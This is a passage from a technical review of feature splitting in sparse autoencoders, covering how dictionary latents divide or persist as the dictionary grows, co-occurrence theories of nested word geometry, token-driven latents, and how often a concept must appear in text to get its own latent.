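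The LBV case looks like a split only because the matching method gives every latent a parent. The latents for LBGs and LTB models are very different from each other and from every latent in the smaller dictionaries. The researchers conclude that both are new latents, and suggest that the similar acronyms may have caused the match. This is plausible because they also found ten pairs of almost identical directions with little shared meaning when they compared the astrophysics and machine learning dictionaries. One pair joins "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" with "Subgraphs and their representations". Text embeddings apparently retain traces of how words are spelled, which can be mistaken for shared topics.

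The researchers also tested whether the matches form a clean tree, with each latent dividing neatly into narrower ones. They matched the largest dictionary to the smallest both directly and through the middle one, which would produce the same families if the tree were clean. The two sets of families agreed mainly for families of up to three latents. For the rest, the overlap was usually between 0 and 0.6.

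Many latents reappear in larger dictionaries when only the size changes. With 16 active latents at every size, more than 1,100 latents from the smallest dictionary had near-copies (cosine similarity above 0.95) in both larger ones. This number fell sharply when more latents could be active.

### Parents and children in one dictionary

The same paper looks for *feature families*, groups of latents within one dictionary, each with a general parent and several specific children. To find them, the researchers recorded how often pairs of latents fire on the same abstract. They linked latents that fire together often enough, kept the strongest links that form no loops, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. They then removed the parents and repeated the search to find smaller families.

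In the median family of the astrophysics dictionary with 3,072 latents, children fired with their parent about 11 times as often as with each other. The ratio was 12 in the middle dictionary and 7 in the largest. For machine learning, it was between 1.2 and 3.5. The astrophysics families look like real hierarchies, in which an abstract activates a general topic and one of its subtopics.

This seems to conflict with the theory that an SAE replaces nested latents with exclusive ones. The two are partly compatible, though, because the method links latents that share as little as a tenth of the abstracts on which one of them fires. The families show that some general latents remain in large dictionaries, but a parent could still miss most of the cases that its children cover.

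### General latents that return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, followed latents in TopK dictionaries over a much wider range of sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. They used 90 million texts and two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open model llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

Their theory assumes that every embedding is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, which they call atoms. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. They prove that a good dictionary with $m$ latents and the right number of active ones recovers every atom for which

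$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so more atoms qualify and the earlier ones still do. A larger dictionary should therefore add rarer features without losing the common ones. The guarantee is modest. If the frequency of the $i$-th atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, the dictionary has to become four times as large to double the number of atoms it is sure to recover.

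The prediction largely held in the experiment. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match in every larger dictionary. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 60% and 66%.

These percentages probably include some latents that have split, because a match needs only a cosine or correlation of 0.7. In the earlier example of dogs and labradors, the small dictionary's "dog" latent has a cosine of 0.97 with the larger dictionary's "other dogs" latent, and their activations have a correlation of about 0.85. The two latents would count as a match even though the second doesn't activate on labradors. The result shows that most latents survive in a recognisable form, but it doesn't show that 70% of them never split.

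One hierarchy shows how splitting can reverse. Peng and colleagues tested latents for the prefix "a" and for longer prefixes such as "ab". The table gives the share of cases in which the best latent for "a" fires, for three of the Gemini dictionaries.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
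| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own latents, and the general latent doesn't fire on most of those cases. It still fires on "ah", which has no separate latent. This is the leftover category that absorption should produce. In the largest dictionary, all four longer prefixes have their own latents, but the general latent again fires on nearly all the cases.

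The larger dictionaries could also use more latents at once, with a limit of 128 at the largest size and 32 at 2,048. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents as well, the dip disappeared. The texts and embeddings stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the SAE objective. It is strong evidence that a tight limit on active latents caused the general latent to fail in this case.

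Dorrell, by contrast, writes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". The two theories differ in what they assume about the objective and the data. Combining a parent and child into one latent always lowers an L1 penalty, but under TopK it helps only if the freed slot is needed for another feature. Peng and colleagues also assume that the strengths of parent and child vary separately. Labradors in the earlier example always had the activation $p + c$, which one latent can reconstruct exactly. If the amounts of $p$ and $c$ vary separately, no single direction can do so, and keeping both latents improves the SAE's reconstruction.

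The 2024 and 2026 studies seem to disagree about the effect of allowing more active latents. Fewer directions recurred across dictionary sizes in the 2024 study, while a general latent recovered in the 2026 study. But the two studies measured different things, and the 2024 study had far less data. With only a few hundred thousand abstracts, extra active latents may describe details that differ from one dictionary to the next. Peng and colleagues also found much the same persistence when they gave every dictionary 128 active latents, which suggests that a high limit need not make latents unstable.

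### What learned embeddings leave open

The text-embedding studies show that splitting is not limited to the intermediate activations of next-token predictors. Splitting could still come from learned computation, because each embedding is the output of a trained network. A latent for periodicity may exist because papers about periodic signals share many words, or because the network learned to recognise the topic even when the papers share few words. Both explanations predict a general latent with narrower ones beside it.

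An untrained network could provide a control. Researchers could average its activations over each abstract, fit dictionaries of several sizes and look for the same families. Splits by shared vocabulary might remain, since random weights preserve information about which words appear. A latent for periodic signals should be much harder to find if the abstracts describe them in different ways, with few words in common.

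GloVe allows a more direct test of co-occurrence. Researchers could fit small and large dictionaries to ordinary GloVe vectors, and then to GloVe vectors computed after shuffling all the words in the corpus. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys the pattern of which words occur together. If music splits into jazz and classical only in the dictionaries from the original text, the split depends on co-occurrence, since the word frequencies, the fitting method and the SAE objective are the same for both texts.

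## Can word co-occurrence alone produce nested features?

Counts of which words occur near each other are enough to arrange word vectors in nested groups, and the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score the next token have a similar arrangement. As a dictionary fitted to such vectors grows, its features should first cover broad topics and then split into narrower ones, although no published study seems to have tested this directly. The arrangement is much weaker in the middle layers of language models, so it may explain less of the splitting there.

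### From counts to word vectors

Raw co-occurrence counts mostly reflect how common each word is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} .$$

Suppose two words each make up a thousandth of a text. If they occurred independently, they would account for one in a million pairs of neighbouring words. If they account for eight in a million, their PMI is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Independent words have a PMI of zero.

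The widely used program word2vec learns word vectors without ever calculating PMI. Its best-known method gives every word one vector $\vec w$ for its own occurrences and another, $\vec c$, for its appearances as a neighbour. Training adjusts the vectors so that $\vec w\cdot\vec c$ separates real pairs from random ones, with $k$ random pairs for every real pair. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the ideal solution must be. For any pair, the odds that an example is real should equal the number of real examples divided by the expected number of random ones. The dot product is the logarithm of those odds, so

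$$\vec w\cdot\vec c = \log\frac{\#(w,c)}{k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|} = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k ,$$

where $\#$ counts occurrences and $|D|$ is the number of pairs in the text. The word vectors and neighbour vectors are therefore two factors whose product is the PMI matrix, shifted by a constant.

This is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every entry. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of about 190,000 words and vectors of at most 1,000 numbers, so most of the matrix's detail had to be dropped. The approximation with the smallest squared error keeps the patterns with the most variance. Word2vec's approximation is slightly different because it gives more weight to frequent pairs.

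A language model has to learn a closely related quantity. To predict correctly, its score for token $y$ after context $x$ must equal $\log P(y \mid x)$, apart from a constant for each context, and

$$\log P(y\mid x) = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + \log P(y).$$

*A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) uses this connection to train a recurrent network that approximates the PMI between each word and $x$, where $x$ is all the text before the word instead of one nearby word. A language model must therefore learn far more than a table of word pairs.

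### Two pairs of siblings

Four words are enough to show how such a matrix produces nested groups. Suppose that "jazz", "blues", "algebra" and "geometry" each have a similarity of 1 with themselves, 0.6 with their sibling and 0.2 with the two words from the other field:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.6\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the independent patterns that make it up. Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the four word vectors along the corresponding direction.

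| Eigenvalue | jazz | blues | algebra | geometry | What the direction separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | + | + | + | + | Nothing; all four words share it |
| 1.2 | + | + | − | − | Music from mathematics |
| 0.4 | + | − | 0 | 0 | Jazz from blues |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | + | − | Algebra from geometry |

The coarse distinction accounts for three times as much variance as either fine one. Vectors with only two dimensions would keep the first two directions, so "jazz" and "blues" would have identical vectors, clearly separated from the vector shared by "algebra" and "geometry".

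The coarse eigenvalue is larger than the fine ones whenever siblings are more alike than words from different fields, whatever the exact numbers. If siblings have similarity $a$ and words from different fields have similarity $b$, the coarse eigenvalue is $1 + a - 2b$ and the fine ones are $1 - a$, so the condition is $a > b$.

### What a growing dictionary might do

We can infer from this how a dictionary would divide the four words as it grows. The table gives the smallest possible reconstruction error for the four nested words and for four unrelated words with perpendicular vectors, assuming that only one latent can be active per word and that the SAE has no constant vector.

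| Latents | Best grouping of the nested words | Error, nested words | Error, unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four together | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | Music; mathematics | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | One field; two single words | 10% | 25% |
| 4 | Four single words | 0% | 0% |

With two latents, the dictionary has one for music and one for mathematics. Adding latents replaces each with latents for single words, which is feature splitting. If the words were unrelated, every grouping would give the same error, so a small dictionary would be no more likely to group "jazz" with "blues" than with any other word. Nested similarity therefore determines which words share a latent before the split, while the objective favors splitting.

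The inference has limits even in this simple setting. An eigenvector can separate music from mathematics by giving them opposite signs, but latents cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents for the same contrast. Word frequency also matters when researchers fit an SAE to running text, because a fine distinction among common words can reduce the error more than a broad distinction among rare ones.

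### A theory for whole taxonomies

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend this reasoning to trees of any depth. They take their trees from WordNet, which links each concept to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". Instead of PMI they use a similar measure that stays between −2 and 2:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

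Earlier work showed that a simplified version of word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximate this matrix.

The theory assumes that $M^\star_{ij}$ depends only on the number of steps between two words in the tree, and that it is positive and falls with every step. Nava and Wyart checked this on English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 positions apart and giving closer ones more weight. They kept 11,735 words that each had a single matching sense. The average fell roughly exponentially with distance $d$, following the curve

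$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d},$$

so each step removes about 71% of the association. Individual pairs scatter around this average, and the theory treats the scatter as noise.

From these assumptions, they prove two results about a tree in which every word has two children. One is that the matrix's eigenvectors can be chosen so that each either depends only on a word's depth in the tree or contrasts the two branches below a single word. This follows because swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances, and therefore the matrix, unchanged.

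The other result is that the largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern that all the words share. After that, the strongest contrast below a high branching point always has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the strongest contrast below a lower one. This is because the matrix of contrasts for a short subtree is a corner of the matrix for a taller one, and the largest eigenvalue of a corner cannot exceed that of the whole matrix.

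Their main example has seven words: "organism", its children "plant" and "animal", and their children "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". With the fitted curve, the eigenvalue is about 3.5 for the shared pattern, 2.7 for the split between plants and animals, and 1.8 each for the splits between flowers and trees and between birds and fish.

### Tests on word vectors and Gemma

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting words. They compared the predicted eigenvectors with those of real word vectors, using the overlap between the spaces spanned by the top $k$ of each:

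$$g(k) = \frac1k\,\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2 .$$

The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the two sets of eigenvectors. The overlap is 1 for identical spaces and about $k/15$ for unrelated ones. The comparison has to use whole spaces rather than individual eigenvectors because splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues in theory, so a little noise can mix their eigenvectors.

The word vectors came directly from the top 2,048 positive eigenvalues of $M^\star$, without running word2vec. They overlapped with the prediction much more than they did after being shuffled among all the words. The overlap also exceeded a stricter baseline that shuffled the vectors only within each tree. The results were similar with a different curve for $f$. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 starting words, the overlap for most trees still exceeded the stricter baseline.

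These vectors contain only co-occurrence statistics, so the result shows that those statistics are enough to produce nested geometry. But it only partly tests the theory, because the researchers fitted the curve to the same matrix they used to build the vectors. They tested whether an average over distances captures enough of the matrix to predict its main directions in particular trees.

Gemma 2B is a more independent test because it learned from different text and by predicting tokens. Nava and Wyart used its unembedding vectors, one for each token. The model multiplies each vector with its final activation to score that token as the next one. The vectors also matched the prediction much better than the shuffled baselines. The match does not depend on whitening, a common preprocessing step that rescales the vectors so they vary equally in every direction across the vocabulary.

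The curve also suggests that the hierarchy is weak for typical siblings. Two siblings are two steps apart, so their average association is only 8% of a word's association with itself. If four words form two pairs of siblings with these values, the direction that separates the pairs has only 17% more variance than the directions that separate words within a pair. With two groups of 50 siblings, the direction that separates the groups has about five times as much variance as those within a group, because many weak similarities add up. A latent for one of these groups could still reconstruct only about a tenth of each word vector's squared length. Co-occurrence should therefore favour broad latents mainly for large categories, or for words that are much closer than average.

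### The geometry of parents and children

A rival explanation is that a language model needs a nested arrangement to control its output. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that adding a vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more likely without making mammals more likely relative to birds.

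This requirement determines the geometry. Adding a vector $\ell$ changes the difference between two tokens' scores by $\ell\cdot(g_1-g_0)$, where $g_1$ and $g_0$ are their unembedding vectors. To leave "dog" and "eagle" equally likely relative to each other, both must have the same dot product with the animal vector. It follows that the difference between the mammal and bird vectors is perpendicular to the animal vector. With suitable lengths, the same is true of the difference between a child and its parent:

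$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}} .$$

So a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular refinement, as in the earlier example, where labradors were $p + c$ and other dogs were $p$. Park and colleagues point out that separate SAE features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would point in similar directions and might be hard to disentangle. They suggest looking for "animal" and the refinements instead, which corresponds to the dictionary of $p$ and $c$ that the L1 penalty disfavours.

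They used Gemma 2B's whitened unembeddings to estimate vectors for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. Adding the vector that points from "plant" to "animal" raised animal words relative to plant words by an average of 5.1 in log-odds, but changed reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. The shift is the same in every text, so these figures can be calculated from the vectors alone. They describe how the output layer responds to a vector, but do not show that the model uses that vector when it processes text.

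The cosine between each parent and its child's refinement was also close to zero, as predicted. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this can happen for trivial reasons. It found the same perpendicular pattern for categories filled with random objects, for "joy" and "sadness", and for random, untrained unembeddings. Whitening makes token vectors closer to perpendicular, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular.

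Suppose that three tokens have perpendicular vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length one. An invented category contains all three tokens, and its vector is their average, $m$. A subcategory contains only the first token, so its vector is $a$. Then $m\cdot a$ and $m\cdot m$ are both 1/3, so $m\cdot(a-m)=0$. The refinement, $a-m$, is perpendicular to the parent however meaningless the categories are, because the child's words are also among the parent's.

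Park and colleagues remove this effect with a control that estimates each category from an independent random sample of 70% of its words, so that some words in the child's sample are missing from its parent's. If the token vectors are perpendicular, each category is estimated by a simple average, and the child has half its parent's words, the cosine should then fall to about −0.24. It fell to around −0.2 for shuffled unembeddings but stayed near zero for the original ones. The trained vectors therefore have structure that the shuffled ones lack, although the perpendicular pattern alone is weak evidence of it.

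Similarity between siblings is more informative. In Gemma, the vectors for categories with a common parent, such as "mammal" and "bird", have clearly positive cosines. Shuffling the unembeddings removes this similarity but leaves much of the similarity between parents and children, which comes from their shared words.

Nava and Wyart then applied the test with 70% samples to artificial vectors generated from their fitted curve. These vectors are built from only a tree and two fitted numbers, with no language model and no output to control. The refinements were again nearly perpendicular to their parents, though with more scatter than in Gemma, and randomly assigned parents gave clearly different cosines. The pattern therefore doesn't require the functional explanation that Park and colleagues gave.

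Nava and Wyart go further, concluding that this organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". Their evidence doesn't establish that for Gemma. Words for similar things occur in similar contexts, and a model also needs to process them similarly, so co-occurrence and function both predict related vectors for birds and fish. Separating the two explanations would require training models on text altered so that words with related meanings no longer occur near each other.

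### Which tokens can come next

An SAE usually receives activations, which describe a word in its context, rather than word vectors. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyses how training shapes the vectors for contexts as well as for words. It groups the training examples by context and records the set of tokens that ever follow each context, called the context's support set.

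Their analysis lets every context have whatever vector gives the best predictions, regardless of the network's architecture. It also assumes at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. When training continues until the loss is almost as low as possible, the matrix of scores separates into two parts:

$$L \approx L^{\text{in}} + R\,L^{\text{mm}} .$$

The first part is finite and gives the tokens in each support set their correct relative frequencies. The second part separates tokens that can follow a context from those that never do. Its multiplier $R$ keeps growing, so it eventually determines the directions of the vectors. The vectors for contexts with the same support set then point in the same direction, even if their next-token frequencies differ.

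For contexts whose support sets only partly overlap, Zhao and colleagues propose a simple approximation in which contexts are similar to the extent that they share possible next tokens. Nested support sets would then produce nested vectors. Suppose a context from algebra has ten possible next tokens and shares six of them with a context from geometry and two with contexts from music. In a large vocabulary, the approximate cosines are 0.6 and 0.2, the same as in the example with four words. Context vectors can therefore be nested, as word vectors can, and the nesting depends on which continuations are possible as well as on how often words occur together.

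The researchers confirmed the predicted similarities in a four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories. The model had 128 dimensions, and its training data had a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. The approximation also matched a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories. Practical models are very different, with far fewer dimensions than tokens in the vocabulary. Most long contexts in a large body of text also occur only once, so their observed support set is a single token. A practical model has to generalise across contexts instead of memorising the continuations of each, and the theory does not cover how it does so.

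### Learned structure with a source in the text

Even if nested geometry comes from word co-occurrence, the model still has to learn it, because co-occurrence counts can affect the arrangement of its word vectors only once they are recorded in its weights.

An untrained transformer with random embeddings assigns different vectors to "jazz" and "blues", but they are no more alike than its vectors for "jazz" and "algebra". For the four words in the example, the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix would be almost equal, so no coarse distinction would stand out.

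Random attention leaves traces of earlier words, which could still add a little of this geometry in the layers above. If "jazz" and "blues" both tend to follow words such as "concert", their average activations over many texts would be slightly more alike, although the effect should be faint in any single activation.

### From word vectors to activations

The main results for Gemma concern unembeddings, and Park and colleagues say their method works only for the final layer. Nava and Wyart tested internal activations in a limited way, giving Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B isolated words such as "Animal" and recording activations at the middle layer. Overlap with the predicted eigenvectors was above the shuffled baselines but much weaker than for the unembeddings. They chose the layer in advance and gave the models no surrounding sentence, so other layers or fuller prompts might show more overlap.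 On present evidence, researchers cannot use the geometry of a model's word vectors as a substitute for the geometry of the activations on which they usually fit SAEs.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also finds hierarchy in the hidden layers, using a different method. It fits linear maps from a concept's activation in one layer to its parent's activation in a later one. Some of the concepts are names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", whose parent is "baseball player". No single token vector represents the whole name, so the model has to combine the tokens before it can categorize the person. Such a hierarchy may still reflect co-occurrence in the text, but a table of associations between single words would not be enough to produce it.

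Some regularities in co-occurrence do not produce nested groups. Nava and Wyart build on a theory by Karkada and colleagues, in which words that vary along a continuous scale form smooth shapes. The months of the year, for example, form a circle because neighbouring months occur in similar texts. A small dictionary could cover that circle with a few latents, one for each season, and a larger dictionary could divide it into shorter arcs. This would look like splitting into subclasses, even though the model's representation may have no gaps between the seasons.

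The theory of word vectors also does not cover splits by context within a single word, such as the hundred latents for "the", and Nava and Wyart excluded ambiguous words from their tests. These splits depend on statistics that relate a whole passage to its possible continuations, and the model has to compute something about the passage to use those statistics.

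## How far does a trained model's dictionary follow the text it was fitted on?

The text predicts much of a trained model's dictionary. In a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, roughly 40% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. In a much larger model, a concept's frequency in the text closely predicted whether a dictionary of a given size had a latent for it. Fitting a new SAE to different text changes which distinctions get their own latents. But a missing latent doesn't show that the model lacks the distinction, because the text may have had too few examples to make the latent worthwhile.

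### How much of an activation comes from its last token

In an untrained transformer, the token at a position largely determines the activation there. Training adds information about context, but the token remains prominent. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared activations from 38,000 prompts with those that each vocabulary token produces when preceded only by the marker that opens a text. In every model and layer they tested, more than 20% of the time, the closest single-token activation came from the prompt's last token or a variant of it with different spacing or capitals. Chance would almost never produce a match in Gemma 2B, one of the models tested, because its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

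The researchers also cut prompts down to their last few tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full activation well at every layer. They measured this by cosine similarity, which may exaggerate the match because a transformer's activations often share a large common component that makes any two of them look alike.

In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, many short token sequences occur millions of times more often than an arbitrary sequence of the same length. An SAE therefore gains most from reconstructing the common sequences. Consistent with this, the public SAE for GPT-2 Small reconstructs more common tokens with less error and fewer active latents.

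Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that between 35% and 45% of this SAE's latents reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Of the first 21 latents for layer 8, they labelled nine as responding to one token, such as "told" or "Pier", and four more as responding to a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

As a check, they recorded which latents fire on a token by itself. In layer 8, 76% fired on at least one token. The single-token results correctly predicted the top token for 39% of these latents (about 30% of the whole dictionary) and at least one activating token for 66% (about 50% of the dictionary). The test may overstate how many latents are about tokens, since a latent for mathematical text could also fire on "algebra" alone. It also misses latents that need both a token and its context, such as one for "the" in mathematical text.

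The same researchers applied this test to public layer 8 dictionaries of different sizes. In small dictionaries, latents could not represent single tokens or small sets of them. In medium-sized ones, latents responded to several tokens, and in the largest they responded to specific tokens. This is the pattern expected from splitting by token, although the researchers did not trace individual latents from one dictionary to the next.

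### Giving every token its own vector

If many latents exist only to reconstruct tokens, an SAE that gets the token for free should be able to use them for something else. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this by adding a lookup table to the decoder. For an activation $a_t$ at a position with token $t$, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{a}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a_t) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t),$$

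where $f(a_t)$ holds the latents' activations and $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ is a learned vector for the token. The encoder is unchanged. The table starts from the activations that tokens produce without context, so from the beginning the latents mainly have to account for what the context adds.

On GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents and reached an ordinary SAE's final quality 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of their latents fired on any single token by itself. The next table shows the relative increase in prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations of Pythia-1.4B, a larger model.

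| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary TopK SAE | Tokenized TopK SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The lookup table helps less in later layers, as one would expect if those layers depend more on context. However, the researchers trained these SAEs on only 70 million tokens, which they say was too few. Some of the table's advantage could also come from starting with useful values.

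The remaining latents also seemed more complex. The researchers scored 20 latents per SAE for complexity, from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE each latent came from. For TopK, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 in the tokenized SAE. One latent there responds to health hazards and another to film plots. Many others still depend on nearby words, such as a latent for "board", "Commission" and "Council". The scores are only suggestive because the samples are small.

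The lookup table isolates token identity better than most experiments on trained models, because its contribution depends only on the last token. But its vectors may include what the model has learned about a word, such as that "jazz" is a kind of music, so some of what the table captures may still come from training.

Two further experiments would help to explain splitting. The first is to train tokenized SAEs at several expansion factors. Dooms and Wilhelm used only one for each model, so they could not see whether tokenized dictionaries split less than ordinary ones as they grow. If they do split less, token identity must cause some of the splitting in ordinary dictionaries. The second is to fit a tokenized SAE to an untrained transformer, where the lookup table should reconstruct nearly all of each activation, leaving the latents only a weak signal from earlier words.

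### Latents that seem to detect reasoning

Even latents that researchers choose for an abstract property can depend heavily on particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that seem to detect reasoning. They selected them by comparing text with written-out reasoning, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, with general text from the Pile, a large and varied collection. For each latent, they took the highest activation in each 64-token passage and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of standard deviation:

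$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{general}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the analysis covered the 100 latents with the highest values. It measured how much of each latent's total activation on the reasoning text came from the 30 tokens that activated it most strongly on average. In the 14 main combinations, between 30% and 78% of the selected latents drew more than half of their activation from those 30 tokens.

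The share varied with the reasoning text, from 30% to 52% for a set of hard mathematics problems and from 63% to 78% for a set of general questions. Vocabulary could explain part of this difference, since a narrower vocabulary makes any latent look more concentrated. The measure can also miss dependence on tokens. It ranks tokens by average activation, so words that appear once or twice can fill the list while contributing little to the total.

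A more direct test was to insert a few of a latent's top tokens into general text. This raised activation by at least a small amount ($d \geq 0.2$) in 45% to 90% of the selected latents, and by a large amount ($d \geq 0.8$) in 23% to 66%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted only the most effective of several ways to insert the tokens. In the one case they examined closely, the most effective way was usually to put the tokens at the start of the text, so the surrounding words mattered little.

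A language model wrote text to further test 248 latents that did not respond to inserted tokens. For each latent, it found passages without reasoning that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. Many of the latents seemed to respond to set phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

These percentages describe only the selected latents, not whole dictionaries. The selection favours latents that separate two kinds of text, which a latent can easily do by responding to characteristic words. The results still show that a latent can pick out reasoning text very reliably without representing reasoning.

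### Why sparsity favours recurring words

The frequency of a token gives an SAE one reason to represent it. Ma and colleagues describe another, which comes from the objective. Suppose that an activation is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a component that varies with everything else in the passage:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

The cue always points along $v_1$. The varying part, $g$, is random and spread evenly over $m$ other perpendicular directions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary has a latent for every direction, so only the L1 penalty prevents a perfect reconstruction. The penalty reduces each latent's activation by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if it was smaller than that.

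With $a = b = 1$, the cue and the varying part are equally large in the original activation. If $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent for the cue has an activation of 0.9, which preserves 81% of the cue's squared length. If the varying part is spread over 100 directions, a typical activation along each is 0.1, about the size of the reduction, so the SAE preserves only about 15% of the varying part's squared length. With 400 directions, it preserves about 1% and represents almost nothing except the cue.

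This example assumes a fixed dictionary with one latent per direction. A wider dictionary could have latents for recurring combinations, such as "wait" in a geometry proof, which would capture some of the variation with a single strong activation. The objective would then favour splitting the cue by context, but only for contexts common enough to justify the extra latent.

### How often a concept has to appear

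In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic made the first careful measurement of how common a concept has to be for an SAE to have a latent for it. They fitted three SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models, and chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. To look for a concept's latent, they gave the model a short prompt naming the concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of the explanation.

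The more often a concept appeared in the text, the more likely it was to have a latent. In all three dictionaries, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 1 million | Once per million tokens |
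| 4 million | About 2.7 million | Once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | About 12 million | Once per 12 million tokens |

When the researchers divided out the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The count of live latents in the largest dictionary may be too low, because a latent that fires once per 12 million tokens has a roughly 43% chance of not firing in a 10-million-token sample.

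The rule roughly predicts when a subclass should split off. If "labrador" appears once in two million tokens, it should usually share a latent with other dogs in the smallest dictionary and have its own in the largest. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which frequent subclasses split first, and with Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data, where SAEs recovered mostly the frequent features.

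It also allows other kinds of splitting. In English, the frequency of the $n$th most common word is roughly $0.1/n$, so there would be only about a tenth as many words above the threshold as live latents. The other latents can represent phrases, grammar and topics, or the same common word in different contexts.

Claude could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. A dictionary can therefore lack a latent for something the model knows. It may still represent that concept through a combination of broader latents, as Templeton and colleagues point out. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

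Their measurement can't separate the effect of the SAE's training text from the effect of the model's, because the two were very similar mixtures. A concept that was rare in the SAE's text was also rare in the model's, so the model may have represented it less distinctly.

### Exceptions to the frequency rule

Later work supports the link between frequency and latents but shows that it isn't a simple law. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which studies bird photographs, attributes the lack of a latent for purple underparts to how few of the birds have them. Searches in large dictionaries call for caution, because more latents mean more chance matches. In the same study, even an untrained SAE matched the annotated concepts better as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents.

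Languages are a clearer exception. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined SAEs trained on text that was 74% English, with the rest in German, French, Spanish and Italian. These five languages had fewer language-specific latents than other languages did. This may be because a latent for a topic often fires in several of the five, so it doesn't count as specific to any of them. A language that appears only in stray passages may get latents that do little more than identify it.

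The rule may also fail when a feature varies along a continuous scale, like the months of the year, because each extra latent reduces the error on it a little. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models this competition between common and rare features. The frequency of the $i$th feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a feature with $n$ latents is $n^{-\beta}$. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features with latents grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\alpha > \beta$, the best allocation spends so many latents on common features that the number covered grows only as

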